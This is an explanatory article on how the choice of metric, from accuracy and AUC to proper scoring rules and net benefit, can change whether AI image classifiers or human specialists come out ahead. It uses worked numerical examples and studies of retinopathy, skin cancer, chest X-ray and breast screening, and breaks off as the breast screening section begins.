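# How the choice of metric changes whether AI or humans come out ahead

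## How people and AI systems are scored, and why the scores can disagree

To test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is better than people at a task, researchers usually give both the same cases and score their answers with a metric, a rule that turns each set of answers into a number. For instance, radiologists and image classifiers read the same scans, and professional forecasters and language models (AI systems that produce text) assign probabilities to the same future events. The human performance used for comparison is called the human baseline, and it may come from one person, an average, a team or a market price.

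A reversal occurs when two metrics rank the same two sets of answers in opposite orders. This can happen without any scoring mistake, because metrics differ in how heavily they count each kind of error. A person and a machine that make different kinds of errors can therefore swap places when the metric changes.

### One thousand cases

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, for example because the patient has a disease. The share of positive cases, here 10%, is called the base rate, or prevalence in medicine. A human and a model each mark every case as positive or negative. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases they mark as positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases they mark as negative. The human has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, while the model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95.

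| | Positives caught | Positives missed | False alarms | Negatives cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 | 81% |
| Model | 60 | 40 | 45 | 855 | 91.5% |

The model's accuracy, the share of all cases it judges correctly, is more than ten points higher than the human's. But marking all 1,000 cases negative would also beat the human, with an accuracy of 90%, while missing every positive case. Nine in ten of these cases are negative, so accuracy here depends mostly on specificity, where the model is strong.

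The error counts are more informative. The human misses 30 fewer positives than the model but raises 135 more false alarms, or 4.5 extra false alarms for each extra positive caught. If a miss does as much harm as 4.5 false alarms, the two perform equally well. If a miss does more harm than that, the human is better. Cost-weighted loss multiplies each error count by a stated weight for the harm that error does, then adds the results. With a miss weighted at 10 and a false alarm at 1, the human's loss is 280 and the model's is 445. With a miss weighted at only 2, the human's loss is 200 and the model's is 125.

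Scoring a yes/no classifier by accuracy is equivalent to treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence and argues that the two errors are rarely equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, for example, a miss may end in death, and a false alarm in needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to record how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated such classifiers. At two of the three conferences, more than half of the papers still used accuracy.

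Balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, is a popular remedy for rare positives. On that metric the human wins, 0.85 to 0.775. But it also weights one kind of error more than the other: with nine negatives for every positive, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as nine false alarms do. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object on this ground to choosing a cut-off by maximising sensitivity plus specificity. That method assumes the two matter equally, which they say is almost never true in medicine, and it ties the cut-off to the prevalence. The relative weight of misses and false alarms then comes from the make-up of the dataset rather than from a judgement about harm.

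Plain accuracy also depends on the share of positive cases in the dataset. If the same human and model are tested on 1,000 cases, 500 of them positive, the human leads by 85% to 77.5%. The model leads only when less than a third of the cases are positive. This is not strictly a reversal, because the cases are different, but it matters because researchers often use test sets with a far higher share of positives than a doctor would see in ordinary work.

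### The ROC curve and the area under it

Most models give each case a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, and somebody picks the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Each threshold gives a pair of sensitivity and specificity values, called an operating point. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots all the operating points a system can reach, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate, 1 − specificity, on the horizontal. The area under the curve, the AUC, is 0.5 for a system that cannot tell positives from negatives and 1 for a system that separates them perfectly. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Researchers first used ROC analysis in psychophysics and radiology, and among the papers that Flores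 and colleagues surveyed, it was the most popular method at the health conference.

The model's full curve in this example starts where the model flags nothing and ends where it flags everything. In between, it passes through the point already given (sensitivity 0.60 at specificity 0.95) and a second point (sensitivity 0.85 at specificity 0.80). With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 0.015 + 0.109 + 0.740 = 0.864.

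The human has one operating point and no curve. A common workaround, the trapezoid rule, is to join that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the ROC plot with straight lines and measure the area beneath them. For a single point, that area is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the human's AUC is 0.85, which is lower than the model's.

The human's point lies above the model's ROC curve. At a specificity of 0.80, both raise 180 false alarms, but the human catches 90 positives and the model catches 85. To catch 90, the model would have to raise 420 false alarms. If a miss is between 4.5 and 72 times as bad as a false alarm, no threshold gives the model a lower loss than the human.

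Comparing the two areas is misleading because they are measured differently. The model's area covers all of its thresholds, including many that nobody would use in practice, while the human's area is based on one point joined to the corners of the plot by two straight lines. If the human had rated their confidence in every case, the resulting curve would normally lie above those lines. The human's 0.85 is therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. Averaging the operating points of several people adds a separate distortion.

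A second limitation is that the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The order and the AUC stay the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy he should have had. Milder versions occur in practice. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for clinical benefit, cites two real models of prostate cancer risk with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61, and the model with the higher AUC was the one with inaccurate probabilities.

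The statistician David Hand raised a deeper objection to the AUC in 2009. For a model whose probabilities are right, the AUC amounts to an average of cost-weighted losses over many cost ratios, and the model's own scores determine how much each ratio counts. Two models with differently spread scores are therefore evaluated under different mixes of costs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls the implied mix undesirable. Van Calster and colleagues still recommend reporting the AUC, but only as a measure of discrimination, the ability to rank positives above negatives. They add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. These positions are broadly compatible. A high AUC is good evidence that a model ranks cases correctly, but testing whether it would decide them better than a person does requires a threshold.

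### Scoring probabilities

In forecasting, and in much of medicine, the answer is a probability, and scoring it as right or wrong discards most of the information in it. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6, for which Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. If they had to choose, both would say yes and be right 60% of the time, so a perfect forecaster and a wildly overconfident one would have the same accuracy. Scoring answers as right or wrong can also hide differences between ways of pooling several people's forecasts. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, take two reports of 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging them gives 0.55 and multiplying their odds gives 0.63, but with a cut-off at one half both answers become yes.

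Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. About 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers compute it by sorting the forecasts into bins, finding the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Calibration is easy to achieve without knowing anything about the individual cases. Someone who says 10% for each of the 1,000 cases above is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

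Scoring rules for probabilities reflect both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is $-\ln p$ when the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it does not, averaged over the forecasts. Lower is better on both. Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40. Alice's expected log score is 0.67, while Bob's is infinite because some events he calls certain will not happen.

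Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. For the Brier score this takes one line. If the forecaster believes $q$ and reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. Not every sensible-looking score has this property. Under the absolute error $|p-y|$, someone who believes 70% can expect 0.42 by saying so and 0.30 by saying 100%. Van Calster and colleagues list the mean absolute error among the improper measures for this reason.

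No amount of skill can remove the $q(1-q)$ term in the formula, and its size depends on the questions. Someone who always states the base rate scores 0.25 when half of the events happen and 0.09 when one in ten does, so Brier scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared directly. A skill score corrects for part of this. It is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of someone who always states the base rate.

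A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs, but many rules are proper, and they can disagree. Suppose 97 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gave every event a probability of 0.999, and another gave every event 0.90.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.999 | 0.030 | 0.208 |
| Always 0.90 | 0.034 | 0.171 |

The bold forecaster does better on the Brier score and worse on the log score. Neither forecaster distinguishes one event from another, and neither is calibrated, since the right constant forecast would have been 0.97. The scores disagree because they penalize forecasts for the three events that did not happen differently. On the log score, the penalty for each of these events is 6.9 for the bold forecaster and 2.3 for the cautious one. The Brier penalty for a single forecast cannot exceed 1, so the bold forecaster's penalty for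 each is only slightly larger (1.00 against 0.81), and its near-perfect forecasts for the other 97 events more than offset the gap.

### A proper score is an average over decisions

The statistician Mark Schervish gave the general explanation in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). A probability is useful when somebody acts on it, and acting on it takes a threshold. One person carries an umbrella when the chance of rain reaches 20%, another only at 60%. Write $t$ for the threshold, and let a miss cost $1-t$ and a false alarm cost $t$. Someone who acts only at high probabilities thus counts false alarms as the worse error, and someone with a low threshold is mainly afraid of misses. In the notation of *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), lightly adapted, the loss to a user with threshold $t$ is

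$$L_t(p,y) = y\,(1-t)\,\mathbf{1}\{p<t\} + (1-y)\,t\,\mathbf{1}\{p\ge t\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Up to technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and proper rules differ only in the weights. Flores and colleagues trace the integral itself to work by Shuford and co-authors in 1966; Schervish recognised it as a sum over yes/no decisions with different costs.

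For the Brier score the weights are equal, and the proof is short. If the event does not happen, the only users who lose are those with thresholds below $p$, who acted. If it does happen, the losers are those with thresholds above $p$, who did not:

$$y=0:\quad 2\int_0^p t\,dt = p^2$$

$$y=1:\quad 2\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-p)^2$$

The factor of 2 only changes the units, so it doesn't affect any ranking. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) states that the average loss is half the Brier score, while Flores and colleagues' version leaves the factor out. For the log score, the weight at each threshold $t$ is $1/(t(1-t))$. When the event happens, the integral becomes $\int_p^1 dt/t = -\ln p$, and the other case works the same way. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 100 at 0.99 and about 1,000 at 0.999.

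This explains why the scores disagree on the 97 events. The bold forecast of 0.999 and the cautious forecast of 0.90 lead to different actions only for users whose thresholds lie between those numbers. These users would act on the bold forecast but not on the cautious one. Since 97% of the events happen, acting is right for users with thresholds below 0.97 and wrong for those with thresholds above it. The bold forecaster is therefore better for thresholds from 0.90 to 0.97, and the cautious one from 0.97 to 0.999. With equal weights, the bold forecaster gains 0.0049 in the first range and loses only 0.0008 in the second, because the first is wider. With log weights, it gains 0.037 and loses 0.073, because those weights are much larger near 1, where the second range lies.

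The scores disagree in the same way on the 1,000 cases. The probability that gives a verdict its best score is the share of cases with that verdict that are positive. For the human, this is a third of the 270 flagged cases and 1.4% of the other 730. For the model, it is 57% of flagged cases and 4.5% of the rest. With these probabilities, the model has the lower, and so better, Brier score (0.064 against 0.070), while the human has the lower log score (0.225 against 0.235). The human has the lower loss at thresholds from 1.4% to 18%, the model has the lower loss from 18% to 57%, and they tie everywhere else. The model's range is more than twice as wide, but the human's is close to zero, where the log score gives thresholds heavy weight.

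Statisticians have argued for both the Brier score's weights and the log score's. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) quote the economist Reinhard Selten's complaint that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give probability zero to something extremely improbable that then occurs. In their example, the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log score, which can result from a single outcome that the forecaster had declared impossible. By contrast, *QSL Comparison*, which compares the quadratic (Brier), spherical and logarithmic rules, concludes that the logarithmic rule is superior when the order of the forecasters matters. Dimitriadis and colleagues see no obvious reason to prefer any one strictly proper rule in general. That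 seems right as far as the mathematics goes, since the weights reflect who will use the forecasts and for what. A forecaster is certain to come out ahead whichever rule is chosen only if their loss is lower at every threshold.

Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, compared automated and official thunderstorm probabilities for the seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. Meteorologists at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology produce the official forecast by editing a copy of the automated one by hand. For next-day forecasts, the edited version had the better Brier score. But the Bureau's storm outlooks depend on two probability thresholds, 9.5% and 29.5%, and the automated forecasts were marginally better on a proper score that gives weight only to those two.

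The way meteorologists edit the automated forecast explains much of the change of winner. They often capped the probability just below 30% to match an outlook of "thunderstorms possible", which helped users with higher thresholds and hurt those with thresholds in the twenties. If the upper threshold had been 35% instead of 29.5%, the meteorologists would have won under any weighting of the two thresholds. The official forecast goes out about 12 hours after the automated one becomes available, so the meteorologists may have had fresher information. That matters when judging their skill, but the change of winner came from the thresholds alone.

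### Net benefit

Where the decision is known, there is no need to average over everybody else's. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced into medicine in 2006, looks at one threshold at a time. With $n$ cases, $TP$ positives caught and $FP$ false alarms,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The fraction $t/(1-t)$ is the weight given to a false alarm relative to a true positive. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from the threshold $t$. Let $P$ be the profit from treating someone who has the disease and $L$ the loss from treating someone who does not. Treating a person with probability $p$ of disease makes sense when $pP > (1-p)L$. The threshold is the break-even probability, so $t/(1-t) = L/P$. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who orders a biopsy only when the risk of cancer is at least 10%, and so implicitly treats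 a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. At a threshold of 5% the ratio is 19 to 1, and at 50% the two errors are equally bad.

The net benefits for the human and the model in the 1,000 cases are as follows, with their verdicts fixed as in the first table.

| Threshold | False alarms as bad as one miss | Human | Model | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.081 | 0.058 | 0.053 |
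| 10% | 9 | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| 18.2% | 4.5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.100 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.013 | 0.041 | −0.286 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.090 | 0.015 | −0.800 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per case, so a net benefit of 0.070 is worth as much as finding 7 positives in every 100 cases with no false alarms. Flagging nobody always scores zero, so the human, whose net benefit is negative at a threshold of 50%, does worse there than no test. The gap between human and model at that threshold is 0.105, the same as their gap in accuracy. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the base rate minus the average of the loss $L_t$ divided by $1-t$, so the two measures always rank two competitors in the same order.

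Comparing a system with flagging everyone and flagging nobody is a useful check on any claim that it is good enough to use. Van Calster and colleagues evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for every woman would have scored 0.43. The model's AUC of 0.91 does not show how small this difference is. The difference is small because nearly half of the tumours were malignant, so operating on everyone was already a fairly good policy for anyone worried about missing a malignant tumour.

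The same study shows that accuracy can fall when predictions improve. Malignant tumours were 23% more frequent in these women than ADNEX predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, every strictly proper score improved, but summary measures of classification such as accuracy got markedly worse. The higher probabilities put more women over the 10% threshold, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. That is an improvement for a surgeon who accepts nine needless operations to find one cancer, but accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer.

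Calculating net benefit requires choosing a threshold, and people disagree about what it should be. When clinicians from several countries were asked about ADNEX, they gave values from 5% to 40%. Vickers and colleagues suggest plotting net benefit over the whole range of thresholds that a reasonable doctor or patient might hold, and would recommend a model that is best throughout that range. Flores and colleagues instead average over the range, using a version of the Brier score that ignores thresholds outside it.

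Four models of breast cancer risk ranked differently depending on the range of thresholds used to score them. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a certain risk, but the recommended cut-off has varied between 1.66% and 3%. One of the models had been built around a cut-off of 2%. Over all thresholds, it had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, its loss was about 18% lower than theirs. It therefore suits a doctor deciding about tamoxifen, but not someone who would act only at a much higher risk.

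## Image classifiers against specialists: a curve compared with single points

In the example of the 1,000 cases, the model had an ROC curve and the human had one operating point. The studies behind the early claims of specialist-level AI had the same imbalance. Between 2016 and 2018, several teams tested image classifiers against doctors who gave one yes-or-no answer per image. The teams chose different ways to compare a group of doctors with a curve.

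### Eyes and skin

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network to find diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. Its AUC was 0.991 on a test set of 8,788 images and 0.990 on another of 1,745. They plotted each ophthalmologist (eight for the larger set, seven for the smaller) as a separate point instead of averaging them.

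They also fixed two thresholds for the network before the test. On the larger set, the first gave a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%, and the second gave 97.5% and 93.4%. Moving from the first to the second catches about 49 more of the 683 images that warranted referral, but adds about 381 false alarms. The second threshold is better only for someone who thinks a miss is worse than about eight false alarms.

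The weak point of the design is that the answer key was the majority vote of the same ophthalmologists. Each doctor's own vote counted towards the key, which favours the doctors. The network could also get no credit for finding disease that most of them had missed. All eight agreed on only 19.6% of the images that the majority wanted to refer.

In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) took the correct answers from biopsy results rather than doctors' opinions. They ran three tests, on 135, 130 and 111 images, with 21 to 25 dermatologists in each, and asked the dermatologists whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 in every test. Esteva and colleagues plotted a point for each dermatologist and one for the dermatologists' average sensitivity and specificity,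 and observed that most dermatologists fell below the network's curve. They drew conclusions of different strength in two places, describing the network as "on par with all tested experts" in the abstract but writing in a figure caption that it outperforms the average dermatologist.

*Man against machine* (Haenssle et al., 2018) compared a neural network with 58 dermatologists at detecting melanoma in 100 images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying skin camera. The dermatologists averaged a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%. At the same sensitivity, the network's specificity was 82.5%. The paper also compared areas under the ROC curve, which were 0.86 for the network and a mean of 0.79 for the dermatologists. The 0.79 is the average of 86.6% and 71.3%, which is the area the trapezoid rule gives for a single point. Scored the same way at its matched point, the network would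 get 0.85, so comparing a full curve with single points accounts for little of its lead.

### Chest X-rays: CheXNet and CheXNeXt

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, compared a network with four Stanford radiologists at spotting pneumonia on 420 chest X-rays. In the first version of the paper, they marked each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three. All four radiologists, and their average, fell below the network's curve. In a later version they switched to the F1 score,

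$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $FN$ is the number of misses. F1 ignores correctly cleared negatives, and it can disagree with the metrics already described. In the example of the 1,000 cases it favours the model by 0.585 to 0.486, whereas balanced accuracy favours the human.

After the change of metric, the network still beat the radiologists' average, with an F1 of 0.435 against 0.387, but the best of the four radiologists now came out slightly ahead at 0.442. The researchers had also changed the answer key. They now marked every reader against each of the other four sets of labels, so the radiologists were marked partly against the network's own labels.

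A year later, much of the same team published a successor, CheXNeXt. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared it with nine radiologists, three of them still in training, on 14 conditions. Three other radiologists, all chest specialists, set the answer key by majority vote. The main metric was now the AUC. For pneumonia, the network scored 0.851 and the radiologists 0.823, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result for pneumonia therefore changed from "better than the average radiologist" to "no clear difference", although the network scored slightly higher both times. That change can't be attributed to the metric alone, because the network, the radiologists and the answer key had also changed.

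In the CheXNeXt study, the radiologists came out ahead by one metric and the network by another, on the same answers. By AUC, the radiologists were significantly better on three conditions (an enlarged heart, emphysema and hiatal hernia), the network was significantly better on one (atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung), and neither was significantly better on the other ten. The average AUC over all 14 conditions was 0.872 for the radiologists and 0.849 for the network. By the share of labels they got right, the network led the fully qualified radiologists by 0.828 to 0.675.

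Both sides of that reversal deserve some caution. The radiologists' AUCs come from a curve that the researchers fitted to nine points, and 0.675 looks too low. The paper gives the qualified radiologists' sensitivity and specificity for four conditions, and they could not have scored 0.675 on any of them unless more than half of the images showed the condition.

### Why the average doctor falls inside the curve

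*Human Versus Machine* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) reviewed studies of this kind and found three recurring flaws: averaging the doctors' sensitivity and specificity, building a human ROC curve from a few points, and matching doctor and model at one chosen point.

Averaging doctors' points on an ROC curve gives a point below the curve, because the curve bows upwards and a straight line between any two of its points runs underneath it. The average of two doctors is the midpoint of such a line. With more doctors, the average lies inside the polygon that their points span, which is also below the curve.

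Suppose two equally skilled doctors share a curve on which sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate raised to the power 0.1 (an AUC of 0.91), but one raises the alarm less readily than the other. A slightly worse model has a curve with the power 0.12 instead (an AUC of 0.89).

| | False-alarm rate | Doctors' sensitivity | Model's sensitivity at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor | 2% | 68% | 63% |
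| Bold doctor | 40% | 91% | 90% |
| Average of the two | 21% | 79% | 83% |

The model does worse than each individual doctor but better than their average, because averaging understates the doctors' performance. A doctor of the same skill with a false-alarm rate of 21% would catch 86% of the positives, seven percentage points more than the doctors' average.

Merry and colleagues conclude that the average always understates human performance. That is right if the question is how well doctors can tell sick from healthy. But a patient who sees one of these two doctors at random faces the averaged rates, 79% and 21%, and would do better with the model set at 21%. Patients are worse off when doctors disagree about when to raise an alarm, and the average reflects this. A better human curve shows what the doctors could achieve if they agreed on a threshold.

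The size of the effect depends on how widely the doctors are spread. In *Man against machine*, the standard deviation of the dermatologists' specificity was 11 points. If all 58 had worked on one curve of the form above, averaging would have lowered their specificity by about two points. The network led by eleven, so averaging alone probably does not explain its lead.

### Curves from few points, and matching at one

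Some researchers extend the trapezoid rule to a group of doctors by joining the outermost points to each other and to the corners of the plot. Merry and colleagues object that doctors cluster in the region that suits their work. Few radiologists would accept a false-alarm rate of 60%, so the boundary there is a straight line through a region with no data. This makes the human area too small in the region where the comparison matters least, because nobody wants to work there.

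Asking doctors for confidence scores instead of a yes or no does not reliably make their results comparable with a classifier's curve. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, examined data from a study of computer-assisted bowel scans. The readers' confidence scores clustered at two separate values, so most of the area under each fitted curve lay where there were no patient data. The area also changed with the method used to fit the curve.

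Matching doesn't use areas. The researcher sets the model to the doctors' sensitivity and compares specificity, or the other way round. Merry and colleagues consider this the most informative of the three approaches, but the researcher still picks the point, and a model may do better than the doctors at one point and worse at another. In the melanoma study, the network did better whether sensitivity or specificity was matched. ecancer's *AI surpasses dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer* reports that at the dermatologists' specificity of 71.3%, the network caught 95% of melanomas, compared with their 86.6%.

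Two problems remain with that match. Haenssle and co-authors matched the network to an average, so the comparison is still subject to the averaging bias. They also chose the network's threshold using the test results, whereas a clinic has to fix one beforehand. The retinopathy study gives some idea of how much this matters. Gulshan and colleagues aimed for a sensitivity of 97% on their development images and came close to it on the two test sets, with 97.5% and 96.1%.

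### A summary curve for doctors

*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) proposed borrowing a method from meta-analysis, the pooling of results from many studies. Statisticians who pool studies of a diagnostic test face the same difficulty, because each study contributes one pair of sensitivity and specificity values. They fit a summary ROC curve through the pairs instead of averaging them. The paper treats each doctor as a study. Standard software can then fit the curve using only each doctor's counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct clearances.

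Their version uses the same family of curves as the two-doctor example,

$$\text{sensitivity} = (1-\text{specificity})^{\theta}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{1}{1+\theta},$$

where a smaller $\theta$ means a more skilled reader. The method assumes that doctors differ mainly in how readily they raise an alarm, which moves them along the curve. A "random effects" term lets them differ in skill as well.

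Oakden-Rayner and Palmer calculated a summary AUC for the 22 dermatologists in one of Esteva and colleagues' melanoma tests, and the dermatologists came out ahead instead of the network. Their summary AUC was 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 0.98, and the network's AUC was 0.94. For CheXNet, the four radiologists' summary AUC was 0.73, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.83 that contains the network's 0.77. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer judge the evidence for a real difference "not compelling", since the test had only four readers and about 60 cases of pneumonia. In a study of knee scans, the clinicians scored 0.953 and the model 0.937, which is consistent with the original finding of no significant difference.

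The CheXNet correction is more convincing because it rests on how little data there was, whereas the skin cancer reversal depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Esteva and colleagues reported that most dermatologists' points lay below the network's curve. If that holds for this test, a curve through the middle of those points can have more area under it than the network's curve only if it rises above that curve elsewhere, where there were few or no dermatologists' points. Under the formula, an AUC of 0.97 implies that a dermatologist who biopsied 1% of harmless moles would catch 87% of melanomas, but nobody tested this. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer also read the dermatologists' points off the published figure by eye.

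The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well. The standard method treats errors as independent, which suits a meta-analysis of studies with different patients. These dermatologists all looked at the same 130 images, 33 of them melanomas, so one unusually hard melanoma would lower many of their scores together. By contrast, the confidence intervals for CheXNeXt's fitted curve allowed for the choice of images but not for the choice of radiologists, as Oakden-Rayner and Palmer point out. They add that CheXNeXt assumed a symmetrical curve, which they consider uncommon in practice.

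### Two models and fifteen specialists

Merry and colleagues prefer to drop the human curve and ask who has the lowest loss at each ratio of costs. They adapt a method that Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi published in 1998 for comparing models with each other. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Two operating points have equal loss when the extra positives that one catches are worth exactly its extra false alarms, which happens when the line between them on the ROC plot has the slope

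$$\frac{\Delta\,\text{sensitivity}}{\Delta\,\text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{FP}}{\pi\,c_{FN}}.$$

Only points on the outer boundary can be best, and the slopes of the boundary on either side of a point give the range of relative weights on false positives and false negatives for which that point is best.

In Merry and colleagues' hypothetical example, two models and 15 specialists screen for diabetic retinopathy at a prevalence of 17.7%. Three specialists and parts of both models' curves make up the boundary. The slopes in the published table are correct, but the conversion from slopes to the relative weights of misses and false alarms is wrong, because Merry and colleagues define the slope with the ratio of positive to negative cases instead of negative to positive. The table below gives the ranges calculated with each ratio, along with misses and false alarms per 1,000 people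 screened.

| Lowest loss | Misses | False alarms | Cost of a miss, in false alarms (recomputed) | As published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | over 44 | under 66 | below 1.07 | below 0.05 |
| Specialist C | 44 | 66 | 1.07 to 4.1 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Specialist B | 30 | 123 | 4.1 to 9.3 | 0.19 to 0.43 |
| Specialist A | 19 | 222 | 9.3 to 15 | 0.43 to 0.70 |
| Model A | 12 or fewer | 329 or more | above 15 | above 0.70 |

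Because of the error, Merry and colleagues recommend Model A for a screening programme in which misses and false alarms are equally bad, and suggest running it at a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.60. At that point Model A gets 34% of people wrong. Specialist C gets 11% wrong, and clearing everybody without looking would get 17.7% wrong. Model B is the best choice for such a programme, narrowly ahead of Specialist C.

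Their second recommendation is also wrong. They assume that 41% of the people who go on to a clinic have the disease and that a false alarm there is five times as bad as a miss, and they choose Specialist C. The correct slope for those assumptions is 7.2, and Model B is the better choice at any slope above 4.33. The 41% should be a third, which is the share of people flagged by Model A at the suggested point who have the disease. Model B is also the better choice at that prevalence.

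The corrected example supports their general argument better than the published one. With the published figures, a model is the best choice for anyone who thinks a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm. With the corrected figures, a specialist is the best choice for anyone who thinks a miss is about 1.1 to 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which covers most views a screening doctor might hold.

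But the three winning specialists are the best of 15, picked after the results were in. Suppose 15 doctors all had a true sensitivity of 0.83 and read 50 positive images, making their errors independently. The luckiest would probably score about 0.92, but that luck would not carry over to new patients. A patient may also get one of the 12 specialists who are not best at any misclassification cost. Merry and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet account for chance variation. Choosing the specialists and thresholds on one half of the images and scoring them on the other half would remove most of this bias.

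### Where image classifiers stand

Later studies have more often tested finished products at a fixed threshold, so each side's result is a single point. In *Man against machine reloaded*, 96 dermatologists and a classifier approved for sale in Europe judged 100 skin lesions. The classifier had a sensitivity of 95.0% and a specificity of 76.7%. The dermatologists averaged 89.0% and 80.7% when they saw only the dermatoscope image. Neither side was better on both measures. If one lesion in ten is malignant, the classifier catches six more cancers per 1,000 lesions and raises 36 more false alarms, so it is better for anyone who considers a missed cancer worse than six false alarms.

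The same product did better in another study included in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, catching 96.2% of cancers at a specificity of 68.8%. The 64 dermatologists caught 77.1% from the image alone and 84.2% when they also had a close-up photograph and notes on the patient, with a specificity near 69% both times. The classifier is ahead under almost any weighting of missed cancers against false alarms. The extra material closed more than a third of the gap in sensitivity, so the result also depends on how much information the doctors are given.

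For pneumonia, the evidence still suggests that AI and radiologists perform about equally. *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia* (2024) used a reference diagnosis based on more than the X-ray. In one group of patients, the AI's AUC was 0.738, between the two radiologists' 0.782 and 0.726, and neither difference was significant. All three scored far higher than the emergency physicians, at 0.577, so the result depends on which doctors the AI is compared with.

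None of these comparisons with specialists tested a system from 2025 or 2026, so they give only a lower bound on what current image classifiers can do. *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (November 2026) still cites the 2017 F1 scores from CheXNet, and attributes the low scores of both the model and the specialists to how ambiguous pneumonia looks on an X-ray.

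## Breast screening: AI against one reader, two readers and a screening programme

In the studies of skin and chest images, each doctor worked alone, but in much of Europe two radiologists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles disagreements. In the United States, one radiologist usually decides. Researchers can therefore compare an AI system with one reader, two readers or a whole screening programme, and the results have differed a great deal.

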